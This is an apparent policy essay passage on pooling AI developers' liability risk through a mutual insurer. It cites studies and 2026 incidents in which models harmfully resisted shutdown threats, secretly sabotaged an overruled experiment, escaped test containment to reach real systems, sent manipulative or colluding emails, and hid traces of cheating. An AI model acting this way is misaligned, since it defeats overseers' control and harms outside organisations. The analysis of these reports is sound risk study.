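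Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers took this consistency as a sign of a fundamental risk rather than a quirk of one company's methods. But Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other choices, and it had seen no such behaviour in real use. A test that pushes nearly every model toward the same behaviour produces high and similar rates of it, whether or not the models would fail together elsewhere.

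More varied scenarios have since shown large differences between models. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put ten models through 35 simulated office jobs, 25 times each. In every job, the model faced a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and had a chance to respond harmfully. The table shows how often the models did so.

| Developer | Models tested | Rate of harmful behaviour |
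|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 4.2% to 18.5% |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 33.1% |
| xAI | 1 | 36.3% |
| Google | 2 | 54.6% to 62.1% |

Different rates are not the same as independent failures, but they do limit how correlated the failures can be. If one model fails with probability p and another with a higher probability q, the correlation between their failures cannot exceed

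ρ_max = √[ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ]

Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 0.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.1%, so the highest possible correlation between their failures is 0.035. Even if every Claude failure coincided with a Gemini failure, most of Gemini's would still happen alone. DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 4.20 have similar failure rates, so their limit is 0.93. Their failures could be almost identical or quite unrelated, and we can't tell which from the rates alone. Zhang and colleagues do report that no two models were vulnerable to the same mix of threats.

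Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found a similar contrast between a severe failure mostly confined to one model and a milder one common to every developer. In one of their simulations, an AI agent at a research lab objects to an experiment, and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took a covert action in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models took none in a combined 200 runs. All twelve models sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission but told their managers.

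Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, warn against ranking models by these results. They refined the scenario by testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have led other models to misbehave. Still, Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast between Gemini and Claude with their own scenarios.

However, a developer's risk can change greatly from one model to the next. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the rate fell from 7.0% to 0.2% between two successive versions of Claude Sonnet. A member's past record may therefore be a poor basis for setting what it pays into a pool.

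In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined the emails that 13 models sent one another while running competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. About one email in eight contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations, and a model's business skill did not predict how often it sent them.

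The same simulations offer weak evidence that bad behaviour can spread. An agent that had received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one in reply. Li and colleagues present this as an association, not proof of cause. If it is causal, two developers' agents could misbehave together because one provoked the other, and testing each model alone would miss this.

### From test failures to liability losses

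The ρ in the pooling formula is the correlation between the dollar losses that two developers cause in the same year. The correlations in these studies are mostly between models' answers to the same question. Even if two models' answers were perfectly correlated, the correlation between their developers' losses could be almost anything.

Suppose tests showed that two developers' models either both have a dangerous flaw or both lack it, with each case equally likely in any year. The correlation between their flaws is then 1. In a year when the flaw is present, each developer has a 2% chance of a catastrophe, so its overall chance is 1% a year. If the catastrophes arise separately, perhaps from unrelated customers' mistakes, both happen in the same year with probability 0.5 × 0.02², or 0.02%, and the correlation between the losses is only about 0.01. But if every catastrophe comes from a single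 attacker exploiting the flaw at both companies at once, the correlation between the losses is 1.

In a pool of five developers, a correlation of 0.01 would hardly matter, but a correlation of 1 would leave no diversification. More testing of the models could not show which value is closer to the truth, because the correlation depends on how a flaw leads to harm.

Tests can overstate how strongly different developers' failures are correlated because they give every model the same inputs. Real customers use different models for different work, and a dangerous situation may arise at only one company. Tests can also understate the correlation because one model's answers in a test don't affect another's. In deployment, an attacker who succeeds against one company can move on to the next, and one developer's agent can mislead another's.

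The rarity of the events a pool would cover makes these results even harder to apply. The models in these tests fail often enough for researchers to count joint failures, though even Chen had only 17 questions that every model in his main test failed. Each pool member might cause a covered event once in a century or less. Because of tail dependence, the correlation between common errors may be a poor guide to the correlation between such rare disasters.

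Independence is a poor starting assumption for a pool, since models from separate companies failed together more often than expected by chance in nearly every test of this, and separate ownership made their failures only slightly more independent. Treating all developers as one risk would also be a mistake, because combining different models' programs still prevented many failures and the worst behaviour in the 2026 tests was concentrated in a few models. The measured correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 are evidence that developers share weaknesses, but they are not estimates of how often those developers would owe damages in the same year.

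## When would a shared weakness produce large claims against several developers?

A flaw shared by several developers costs a pool nothing until it harms people and more than one developer has to pay. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, but neither faced a catastrophic claim as a result. The danger to a pool depends on which events must follow a flaw before it leads to a claim, and on how many of those events would happen to several developers at once.

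### From flaw to claim

A shared flaw has to pass five steps before it becomes a loss that hits several members together.

1. Several developers' models, or the systems around them, have the flaw.
2. Something triggers it at several of them, such as an attack or an unusual request.
3. It does severe harm in each case.
4. Courts hold each developer responsible, or each developer settles because it expects to lose.
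5. The claims fall in the same period of cover, usually a year.

The contract determines which year a claim belongs to. Some liability policies cover harm that happens during the year, while others cover claims that victims make during the year, even if the harm happened earlier.

Each step after the first gives one developer a chance to escape while another does not, so the correlation tends to fall along the way. Let f be the chance that a firm has the flaw in a given year, and q the chance that the flaw then leads to a claim. If two firms pass the later steps separately, the correlation between their claims is

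ρ_claims = ρ_flaws × q(1 − f) / (1 − fq)

When a flaw is uncommon, the correlation between claims is about ρ_flaws × q, where ρ_flaws is the correlation between flaws and q is the probability that a flaw leads to a claim. If one flaw in twenty leads to a claim, the claims are only about a twentieth as correlated as the flaws.

The table shows two developers whose flaws are perfectly correlated. The numbers are illustrative and give each firm a 1% yearly chance of a large claim, as in the earlier five-firm example. In the last column, a single attack triggers the flaw and does severe harm at both firms or at neither.

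| Step | Chance of passing it | Correlation if the firms pass each later step separately | Correlation if one attack harms both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firms have the flaw | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Something triggers it | 50% | 0.44 | 1 |
| The harm is severe | 20% | 0.08 | 1 |
| A court holds the firm responsible | 50% | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Both firms' claims fall in the same year | 50% | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Each firm's individual risk is the same in both columns. But when one firm has a claim, the chance that the other has one in the same year is 3% if they pass the steps separately and about 26% if one attack harms both. A pool of five firms would reduce the variability of each member's costs by 54% if the correlation between every pair were 0.02, almost as much as if the firms were independent. If the correlation were 0.25, it would reduce variability by only 37%.

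Steps between a shared weakness and a large claim reduce the correlation between firms' claims only if each firm passes them separately. If the firms pass a step together, it makes a joint disaster less likely, but a disaster that does occur would still affect them all. For any particular threat, it helps to identify the steps that a single event would decide for all firms.

### Four scenarios for a pool of five

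Suppose again that each of five firms can pay $4 billion and that a severe failure at any one of them causes $10 billion in damage.

| Scenario | What a single event settles for several firms | Large claims to expect | Could the pool spread the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone misuses one firm's model for a single attack | Nothing | One | Yes |
| One method of attack works on several firms' models | The trigger, if attackers reuse the method quickly | One to five | In full for two claims, in part for three or four |
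| Someone compromises a shared supplier | The trigger and usually the timing | Usually none, possibly five | Only if few of the firms cause severe harm |
| Similar training produces the same dangerous tendency | Possibly the trigger | One at first, more if a fix is slow | Yes, if the accidents come one at a time |

A pool works best when a single model is misused. If a criminal group uses one developer's model to shut down a hospital network, rival models might have helped just as readily, but the group needed only one. The shared weakness therefore leads to a claim against only one developer, and each pool member pays $2 billion of the $10 billion owed. Even if the group had used two developers' models in the attack, the victims could recover their losses only once. A court might divide the $10 billion between the two developers, but the pool would owe the same total.

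A method of attack becomes more dangerous to a pool when people reuse it for separate attacks. Someone might publish a jailbreak that works on most models, or plant a malicious instruction on a web page that every company's agents read. If three members each owed $10 billion, the pool would pay $20 billion of the $30 billion, compared with $12 billion if they had paid separately. If all five members owed that much, the pool would pay no more than the members would separately. The jailbreak experiments described earlier suggest that an attack would often fail on some models, though an attacker who tailored the method to each model could succeed more often.

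A compromised supplier can affect every customer on the same day, but most supplier failures interrupt service or expose data without causing catastrophic harm. When the harm is worse, each developer can try to blame the supplier, and those that checked its work may escape liability, so the outcome at the fourth step can differ between firms. Blaming the supplier would help developers less if it were a small company that could not pay, because victims would then have more reason to pursue the developers.

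Developers also supply AI models to other businesses. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude risks they cannot yet cover, such as these businesses' losses from a failure at their AI supplier. This would protect insurers from accumulation risk, but businesses without cover would probably press the developer harder for compensation.

The hardest scenario to judge is one in which similar training gives different developers' models the same tendency. Liu and Gold report for CNN that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic and OpenAI models with lowered safeguards, models from both companies used social engineering to pressure a human approver during an unauthorised task. Rivals also tend to reach dangerous abilities at about the same time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, OpenAI tightened its controls in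 June 2026 as its models neared its top threshold for biology, and Anthropic did much the same. But a common tendency can cause accidents in different places and years. A pool of five could pay for one such accident while the other members looked for the same problem in their own models.

### The 2026 incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in described earlier, in which several of its models escaped from a test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, starting in April.

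A testing company that made the same mistake for several developers could expose them all to claims, even if their models had nothing else in common. Anthropic gave Claude exercises in which it had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the tests. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A wider search later brought the number of incidents to four, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in tests built by the same partner.

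The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents looked alike, but OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, while Claude used a connection that should not have been there. Fixing the software flaw at OpenAI would not have closed the connection at Anthropic. Among the Claude models, Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped once it recognised this. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

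TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), the company resumed work in offline environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes keeping models in isolated environments during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when the company uses them internally.

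On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on US government websites. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

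Both developers therefore passed the first two steps within months of each other, and neither passed the third. This supports the idea that companies with similarly capable models have similar problems. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a few minor incidents cannot show how often such failures would do severe harm, or whether they would do so at both companies. Anthropic had also run its cybersecurity tests without the safeguards on its public models, and it says those safeguards would have blocked the break-ins.

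The incidents also seem closer together in time than they were, partly because of when the companies looked for them. Anthropic found its April incident in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. If a pool covered claims made during the year, one member's disclosure could prompt every other member to search its old records, and harm from several earlier years could lead to claims in a single year. The fifth step would then do little to separate the firms.

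### Would the first accident protect the others?

One counterargument is that the first accident warns everyone else, much as a fault at one reactor leads operators to check similar ones. Anthropic's response in July 2026 supports this. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day it found the first suspicious records and identified the three incidents the next day. It has since added an automatic monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

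The value of a warning depends on how soon the other firms can act on it. Suppose five developers share a hidden flaw that causes a catastrophe at each of them about once in ten years, at random times. After the first catastrophe, the chance that at least one of the other four has its own before they all fix the flaw is

1 − e^(−0.4t)

where t is the delay in years and 0.4 is the four firms' combined yearly rate.

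| Time from the first catastrophe to the fix | Chance of a second one |
|---|---|
| Two days | 0.2% |
| Three months | 10% |
| One year | 33% |
| Two years | 55% |

The delay includes the time to notice what happened. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest incident, and the first two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. TechSpot describes a similar delay in Australia, where an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a government statistics portal in June and the authorities learned of it only in September. A catastrophe would be much more obvious, although investigators might still need months to trace it to a particular flaw in a model.

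Models that hide their actions could lengthen the delay. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that some OpenAI models left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating. Developers may also be slow to tell their rivals. OpenAI has promised to publish straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases involving outsiders, which probably matter most to a pool, will take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common disclosure standards.

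Some problems also take much longer to fix than others. A developer can close a network connection in hours, but removing a bad tendency may require new training. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model behind the September escape and planned a fresh run instead.

The strongest objection is that failures may cluster in time. An attacker who finds a weakness in five companies' models can exploit it at all five on the same day, before anyone has been warned. A tendency that appears only above a certain level of ability could also emerge in several new models within a few months.

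Bengio and colleagues warn that tests before release may miss such a tendency if models recognise that they are being tested. In July's findings, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, but then wrongly decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed 2026. In both cases, a model's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to how it will behave in real use.

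A warning also changes the other developers' legal position. Before the first accident, a developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, but that argument is much harder to make for a rival that leaves the same flaw in place afterwards. The warning therefore makes a second accident less likely, but if one happens, a claim is more likely to succeed.

The patching argument seems strong for faulty suppliers and for accidents that occur one by one. But patching offers little protection against a fast attack on every model, which is the event most likely to exhaust a pool.

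### When the law changes for everyone

Claims against different developers can become correlated without any shared technical failure. A court might decide that an AI model is a product whose maker is liable for defects even if it was careful, or that developers must pay for crimes their models helped people commit. One influential ruling could increase every developer's liability at once, including liability for harm already done, and a software patch would not reduce it.

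Something similar happened in the US liability insurance crisis of the 1980s. Trebilcock, in *The Social Insurance-Deterrence Dilemma of Modern North American Tort Law*, argues that changes in liability rules and the size of damages made many risks harder for insurers to price. *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis* describes a shortage of cover in the first half of the decade and steep price rises from 1985, and attributes both to growing liability. Asbestos claims rose most, but other product claims rose too.

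The crisis affected cities as well as manufacturers. According to *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis*, insurers cut the cover of Hartford, Connecticut, from $31 million to $4 million. Mississauga, Ontario, paid double the premium while its cover fell from $15 million to $7 million. Insurers' expectations about courts affected many policyholders at once, so a city could face higher premiums or less cover without becoming more dangerous. Insurers could not diversify that risk by selling more policies, since the new customers faced the same courts.

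The crisis may also have had causes other than changes in the law. Interest rates fell in the 1980s, which reduced what insurers could earn by investing premiums, and some critics accused the industry of price gouging. Either could have raised prices for everyone, so the crisis shows that liability insurance can fail in many industries at once, but not how much of the failure was due to the courts.

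A ruling would do most to correlate claims against AI developers if several of them had already caused similar harm. Suppose one ruling decides responsibility for both firms in the earlier two-firm example. If their accidents were separate, the correlation after that step rises only from 0.04 to 0.09, because severe harm at both is still unlikely. If one attack had harmed people through both firms' models, the correlation rises from 0.49 to 1.

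Many smaller harms could have the same effect as one attack. Trout and colleagues note that AI companies were already facing wrongful-death suits in 2025. Suppose five developers each faced 1,000 such claims of $10 million, and courts had been dismissing them. If a higher court then ruled for the victims, each developer would owe $10 billion, and pooling would again add nothing.

Whether those claims reached the pool would depend on its aggregation clause, the contract term that determines when several losses count as one. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers specify what must connect the losses for them to be combined. If each death counted separately, no claim would be large enough for a pool that covers only catastrophes, and the developers would pay alone. If all the deaths linked to one developer's model counted as a single loss, each of the five developers could make a $10 billion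 claim on the pool in the same year.

Courts usually act more slowly than software fails. A ruling in one US state does not bind courts in the others, and appeals can take years, so a mutual would often have time to raise its premiums for future harm, though not for harm that had already happened.

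## What is a pool worth when its members' losses are correlated?

Economists have argued since the 1960s that sharing losses can make sense even when the losses are correlated, and the leading case for an AI mutual relies little on diversification. A pool can steady its members' costs, provide more money for victims, reduce accidents, and improve information about risks. Correlation weakens the first two benefits but does much less harm to the other two, and it can even make the information more valuable.

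### Sharing the total loss

In 1962 the Norwegian economist Karl Borch worked out how a group of insurers should divide their losses. He called a division efficient if no other division would make one member better off without making another worse off. Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, restates the condition for this:

k_r · u_r′(y_r) = k_s · u_s′(y_s)

The condition must hold for every pair of members r and s in every possible outcome. Here y_r is what member r has left after paying its share, and u_r′ is the value it places on one more dollar. The k's are constants that depend on how good a deal each member negotiated.

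Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. Firm B values an extra dollar equally in both, while firm A values it as much as B does in a good year and twice as much in a bad one. Both would gain if A promised B $1.50 in good years in exchange for $1 in bad years. Once the ratio between their valuations is the same in every outcome, no such swap remains. The members then have only one way to divide any given total loss, so each member's payment depends on that total and not on who caused it.

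A member's share of each extra dollar of loss equals its risk tolerance divided by the total risk tolerance of the group. In a pool of five identical developers, each would pay a fifth. If one of the five had as much risk tolerance as the other four combined, it would pay half of every extra dollar, including losses that its rivals caused.

Borch starts from the joint probabilities of all the members' losses, so his analysis applies however correlated those losses are. If one of the five firms in the earlier example causes a $20 billion loss, each pays $4 billion. If all five do, each owes $20 billion, exactly as it would on its own, and the pool transfers nothing. The agreement can be worth very little and still be efficient, because efficiency only means that no other division among these five firms would be better for all of them.

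The formula for the diversification floor shows how much it is worth. Subtracting the variance of a member's cost in the pool from its variance alone gives

σ² − σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ] = σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/N)

With five members, pooling removes 80% of the variance if losses are independent, 60% if ρ is 0.25, and none if ρ is 1. As long as the variance is finite, equal sharing among similar members never increases it. So the strongest version of Borch's case is that correlation makes a pool less useful but not harmful.

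His other assumptions fit frontier developers less well. He assumes that the members dislike risk, agree on the probabilities, hide nothing from one another and cannot trade with outsiders. Developers keep many secrets and disagree about how dangerous their models are. Limited liability also weakens the assumption that they dislike risk, since a firm with $4 billion loses the same amount whether it owes $20 billion or $100 billion.

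The members would also have to bargain over how to divide the risk. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, found that insurers will generally not reach an efficient division if each simply accepts the market price of risk. His theory does not determine which efficient agreement they should choose. Buhlmann and Jewell (1979), in *Optimal Risk Exchanges*, add that some efficient agreements require large fixed side payments between members.

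### Reserves and mutuality

In 1974 the economist John Marshall contrasted two theories of insurance, reserves and mutuality. Under the reserves theory, an insurer promises fixed payments and holds enough money to make them in nearly every year. Under mutuality, members agree in advance how to divide whatever losses occur. His *Insurance As a Market in Contingent Claims*, from the same year, draws a similar distinction between insurers that hold funds and insurers that act as brokers. Large insurers have a cost advantage when they hold funds, but it mostly disappears when they act as brokers.

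Correlation is most damaging to the reserves approach. If the five firms fail independently, a fund of $20 billion falls short about once in 1,020 years. If half of their risk comes from a common shock, the fund needs $100 billion to be equally safe, although average claims are still $1 billion a year. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting their money at risk, the cost of the reserves rises from $1 billion a year to $5 billion. The firms would have to pay this on top of the expected claims, and few would buy insurance at that price.

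A mutual without a fund avoids this cost because it never promises that total losses will be manageable. But when the shock occurs, its members cannot pay in full, and their victims bear the shortfall.

Doherty and Dionne (1993), in *Insurance with Undiversifiable Risk*, argue that an insurance contract should separate the part of a loss that diversifies from the part that does not. One way to write this uses A, the average loss across all members:

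X_i = A + (X_i − A)

The pool insures only the difference between each member's loss and the average loss, A. These differences always add up to zero, so the members can settle them among themselves. If only one of the five firms loses $20 billion, it receives $16 billion and the other four pay $4 billion each. If all five lose $20 billion, nobody pays or receives anything. Each member bears the average loss itself or finds someone outside the pool to take it.

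Doherty and Dionne show that when losses are correlated, contracts of this kind lead to more trade than conventional policies and leave the parties better off. A mutual provides such a contract automatically because its policyholders, as owners, bear the common part of the loss. This helps explain why mutuals spread during the liability crisis of the 1980s. *A theoretical note on the mutual insurance cooperatives* (Wu, 2005) gives medical malpractice and pollution liability as examples.

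The argument favours mutuals over conventional insurance but does not show that a mutual is worth much to a group that mostly fails together. If most of each loss is common to all members, the pool has little left to insure. Wu also points out that an ordinary insurer can sell a similar contract by sharing its surpluses with policyholders, and that mutuals find it harder to raise money from investors. *Individual Risk and Mutual Insurance* (Cass, Chichilnisky and Wu, 1996) reaches a compatible result for a whole economy, where the efficient arrangement uses mutual policies to pool individual risks and separate securities to spread collective ones.

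### Sharing losses that nobody can price

The economist Göran Skogh offered a different defence of mutuals in 1999, and it suits a new technology particularly well. Members who divide losses after they occur only need to believe that they face similar risks, whereas an insurer that sets its premium in advance has to estimate how likely a loss is.

Faure and Porrini (2017), in *Göran Skogh on Risk Sharing and Environmental Policy*, retell Skogh's story of two shipowners with similar ships, cargoes, crews and routes. Neither knows the odds of a sinking, but each can see that the other's odds are about the same, so both gain by agreeing to split a loss. They invite others to join, give the owners of more valuable ships larger shares, start collecting money in advance, and eventually write safety rules. *Decisions under unpredictable losses* tested this risk-sharing principle in an experiment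 and found support for it.

Skogh assumed that the members' losses were independent. Wu suspects that he did not need to, and a short argument suggests that she is right. Suppose the members know only that swapping their names would not change the odds of anything. If their total loss in some year is L, then by symmetry each member's expected part of it is

E[X_i | L] = L / N

A member on its own therefore pays L/N plus a random amount that averages zero. Sharing removes the random amount, so a risk-averse member that expects to pay in full should prefer to share, whatever the correlation. If all members always suffer equal losses, the random amount is always zero and sharing changes nothing. The argument holds only if the expected loss is finite, so it does not apply to the heaviest tails described earlier.

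Frontier developers would have the most trouble believing that their risks are equal. Members can adjust their shares if they know their relative risks. In Wu's example, a farmer who plants twice as much land takes twice the share. *The Diversification Theorem Restated* (Skogh and Wu, 2005) adds that members can differ in how much they dislike risk and still gain from sharing it. But nobody has a measure of a model's danger as simple as land area. In the simulated office jobs described earlier, rates of harmful behaviour ranged from 0.2% to 62%, and a developer near the bottom of that range would probably not agree to equal shares with one near the top.

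Ideally, a pool's members would be equally likely to fail, but from unrelated causes. Two shipowners on the same route face similar odds partly because they sail through the same storms. Likewise, the features that persuade AI developers that their risks are equal, such as similar training and customers, may also make them fail together.

### What victims gain

Correlation reduces what victims get from a pool about as fast as it reduces diversification. The table uses the same five firms, each with $4 billion and a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion loss. The first row assumes that members always pay in full, as in the variance formula, while the other rows account for their limited funds.

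| | Independent losses | Half of each firm's risk shared | All five always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the variability of each member's yearly cost | 55% | 23% | 0% |
| Share of expected damages that victims receive without a pool | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of expected damages that victims receive with a pool | 98% | 60% | 20% |

When half of the risk is shared, the pool still roughly triples victims' expected compensation. As in the heavy-tailed example, the members pay for the increase, and each member's expected payments rise from $40 million to about $119 million a year.

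The last column is an extreme case because it assumes that the firms have equal losses and equal wealth. Suppose one attack hits all five, but one firm owes $12 billion and the others owe $2 billion each. Without a pool, the worst-hit firm can pay only $4 billion, so victims receive $12 billion of the $20 billion owed. With a pool, each firm pays $4 billion and victims receive the full amount. The additional $8 billion comes from the other four firms, even though the same attack hit them too.

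Differences in wealth can also help victims, depending on the pool's rules. Suppose five firms each owe $20 billion, and one has $40 billion while the others have $4 billion each. If the firms split the total equally, the rich firm pays only $20 billion and victims receive $36 billion, the same as without a pool. If the firms must instead cover one another's unpaid damages, as Friedman proposes, victims receive $56 billion. But the rich firm, which would otherwise have survived with $20 billion, goes bankrupt.

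That firm would want compensation for joining, which is the kind of side payment Buhlmann and Jewell describe. If the shock has a 0.5% chance each year, the firm's promise to the others costs it $100 million a year on average, or $25 million for each of them. The four poorer firms would have little reason to pay, because in this scenario they lose their $4 billion either way and only their victims gain. A government might therefore have to require the arrangement.

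Offshore oil companies have faced a similar problem. Faure and Porrini describe two pools for their pollution risks, Oil Insurance Limited and Oil Casualty Insurance Limited, which offered up to $300 million of cover. Representatives of BP and Shell told researchers in 2013 that the pools did too little to distinguish good risks from bad, and the largest companies feared they would end up guaranteeing smaller ones. A pool of frontier developers could lose its richest members for the same reason, and with them most of the money available to help victims after a common shock.

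### Preventing losses

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) concedes that pooling is not very effective for catastrophic risks. He wants insurers involved because an insurer with a lot of its own money at stake has to study how disasters happen, monitor its customers and insist on safeguards, which it still has reason to do when its customers' losses are correlated.

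In his longer article on regulation by insurance, Trout finds that mutuals account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer. Members of a mutual keep the savings when accidents fall, understand one another's technology better than an outside insurer could, and can put pressure on a careless member. He compares the benefit to fire insurance, where making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, which the owner ignores but a company insuring the whole street takes into account.

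The five-firm example shows roughly how strong the motive would be. Suppose a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.25%. The table shows what that reduction is worth per year, on average, when each firm can lose at most $4 billion.

| What the measure fixes | Value to one firm on its own | Value to all the members of a pool | Value including victims |
|---|---|---|---|
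| A flaw at one firm | $10 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| A flaw common to all five | $10 million | $50 million | $250 million |

Research costing $30 million a year would be worthwhile for the pool whether one firm has the flaw or all five do, but not for any firm acting alone. If only one firm has the flaw, the pool gives the other four a reason to want it fixed. If all five have it, they already have that reason, and the pool mainly lets them share the cost.

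However, the second row shows a weakness in the argument that Trout does not discuss. The members lose all their money whether one firm fails or five do, so they value preventing a $100 billion disaster no more than preventing a $20 billion one. With correlated losses, members still have a motive to prevent disasters, but it is too weak for the worst ones. Capping each claim would partly correct their priorities. Trout suggests that lawmakers require each developer to have cover of about $2 billion or more. A mutual that paid exactly $2 billion per claim could afford five claims at once, so a common flaw would cost it five times as much as a flaw at one firm, though the most it could lose would still be small compared with the harm.

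The nuclear industry provides the main evidence that mutuals prevent accidents. Inspection findings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations help set what operators pay NEIL, the industry's mutual insurer. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, which can be severe. In one case Trout describes, it got two top executives at a plant's owner dismissed by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He reports that critical safety incidents at US plants have since fallen more than tenfold, and credits insurers with much of the decline.

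It is hard to say how much credit they deserve, since the commission tightened its rules in the same period. Trout also acknowledges that an ordinary insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, was already covering operators' liability at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. By his account, operators had been legally bound to help pay for one another's accidents since 1975, yet did not form a mutual or police themselves effectively until after 1979, when they began paying premiums in advance. A duty to pay after a disaster was apparently not enough to make them police themselves effectively. For AI developers, this suggests that inspections and advance premiums matter more for prevention than the promise to share losses.

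### Lessons from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, are much more sceptical. They argued in 2025 that liability insurers probably won't price AI cover in a way that encourages firms to reduce their risks. As Trout summarises their case, cyber insurers have struggled to judge how careful a company is, and AI insurers would find it even harder. Premiums would depend on crude measures such as size and industry, so a developer that spent more on safety might pay no less.

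Their more troubling evidence is that insurance can hinder learning. After a breach, some cyber insurers supply lawyers who stop the outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because a written account could become evidence of negligence. This lowers the company's legal risk, but the company never finds out exactly what went wrong and may be attacked the same way again.

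Trout accepts that this happens but replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. He adds that even crude premiums rise as a company deploys more AI, which would discourage developers from expanding recklessly. To stop lawyers from hiding evidence, he wants transparency laws and liability that does not depend on proving negligence.

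The record of cyber insurance seems to be a fair warning about ordinary insurers, but a less reliable guide to a mutual of frontier developers. Cyber insurers compete for large numbers of customers, and most of their policies are small or exclude catastrophes. If an insurer pays for safety research, its customers may use the results and then switch to a cheaper rival. A mutual with five members and very large policies could afford to examine each member closely, and would have fewer rivals.

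But a mutual might have an even stronger motive to hide bad news. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed for a settlement to avoid further publicity. Developers who feared for their industry's reputation might do the same. Courts also tend to judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry. Trout notes that an insurer covering the whole industry might therefore prefer modest standards, since a big improvement by one member would make the others look careless. His proposal for liability without proof of negligence would remove the motive to keep standards modest, but not the fear of bad publicity.

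### What members could learn from one another

Information is the one benefit that correlation clearly makes more valuable. Developers would learn little about their own models from an accident at another firm unless the models shared a flaw, in which case a prompt report could prevent the next disaster. In the earlier example of five firms sharing a hidden flaw, fixing it in three months instead of a year cut the chance of a second catastrophe from 33% to 10%. A mutual that sped up the fix that much would be valuable even if it never paid a claim.

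A mutual could also study the correlation itself. Each developer sees mainly its own incidents, but an insurer with access to every member's incidents could check whether the same causes recur. Near misses would be especially useful because they happen more often than disasters. Trout argues that insurers can make reasonable estimates with very little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report of the time put it at one in 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right.

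Such an estimate stayed useful for reactors because they changed slowly, but AI models change too fast for that. But Trout points out that an insurer can cheaply test a working model by attacking it, which nobody can do with a nuclear plant. Such tests would reveal shared weaknesses sooner than they would reveal how often those weaknesses lead to large claims.

Competition makes sharing incident reports awkward because they may contain a developer's technical secrets. Antitrust law could be another obstacle. According to Trout, the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of US federal antitrust law, but it would not protect a mutual that arbitrarily excluded a rival. Cyber insurers, who face similar problems, have only recently begun to combine some of their loss data.

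Developers could share incident reports without insuring one another, perhaps through the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. A mutual would have one extra way to get honest reports, because insurers can refuse to pay a policyholder that breaks its contract. But refusing to pay a dishonest member after a catastrophe could also leave that member's victims without compensation.

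## Who could carry the losses that hit all developers at once?

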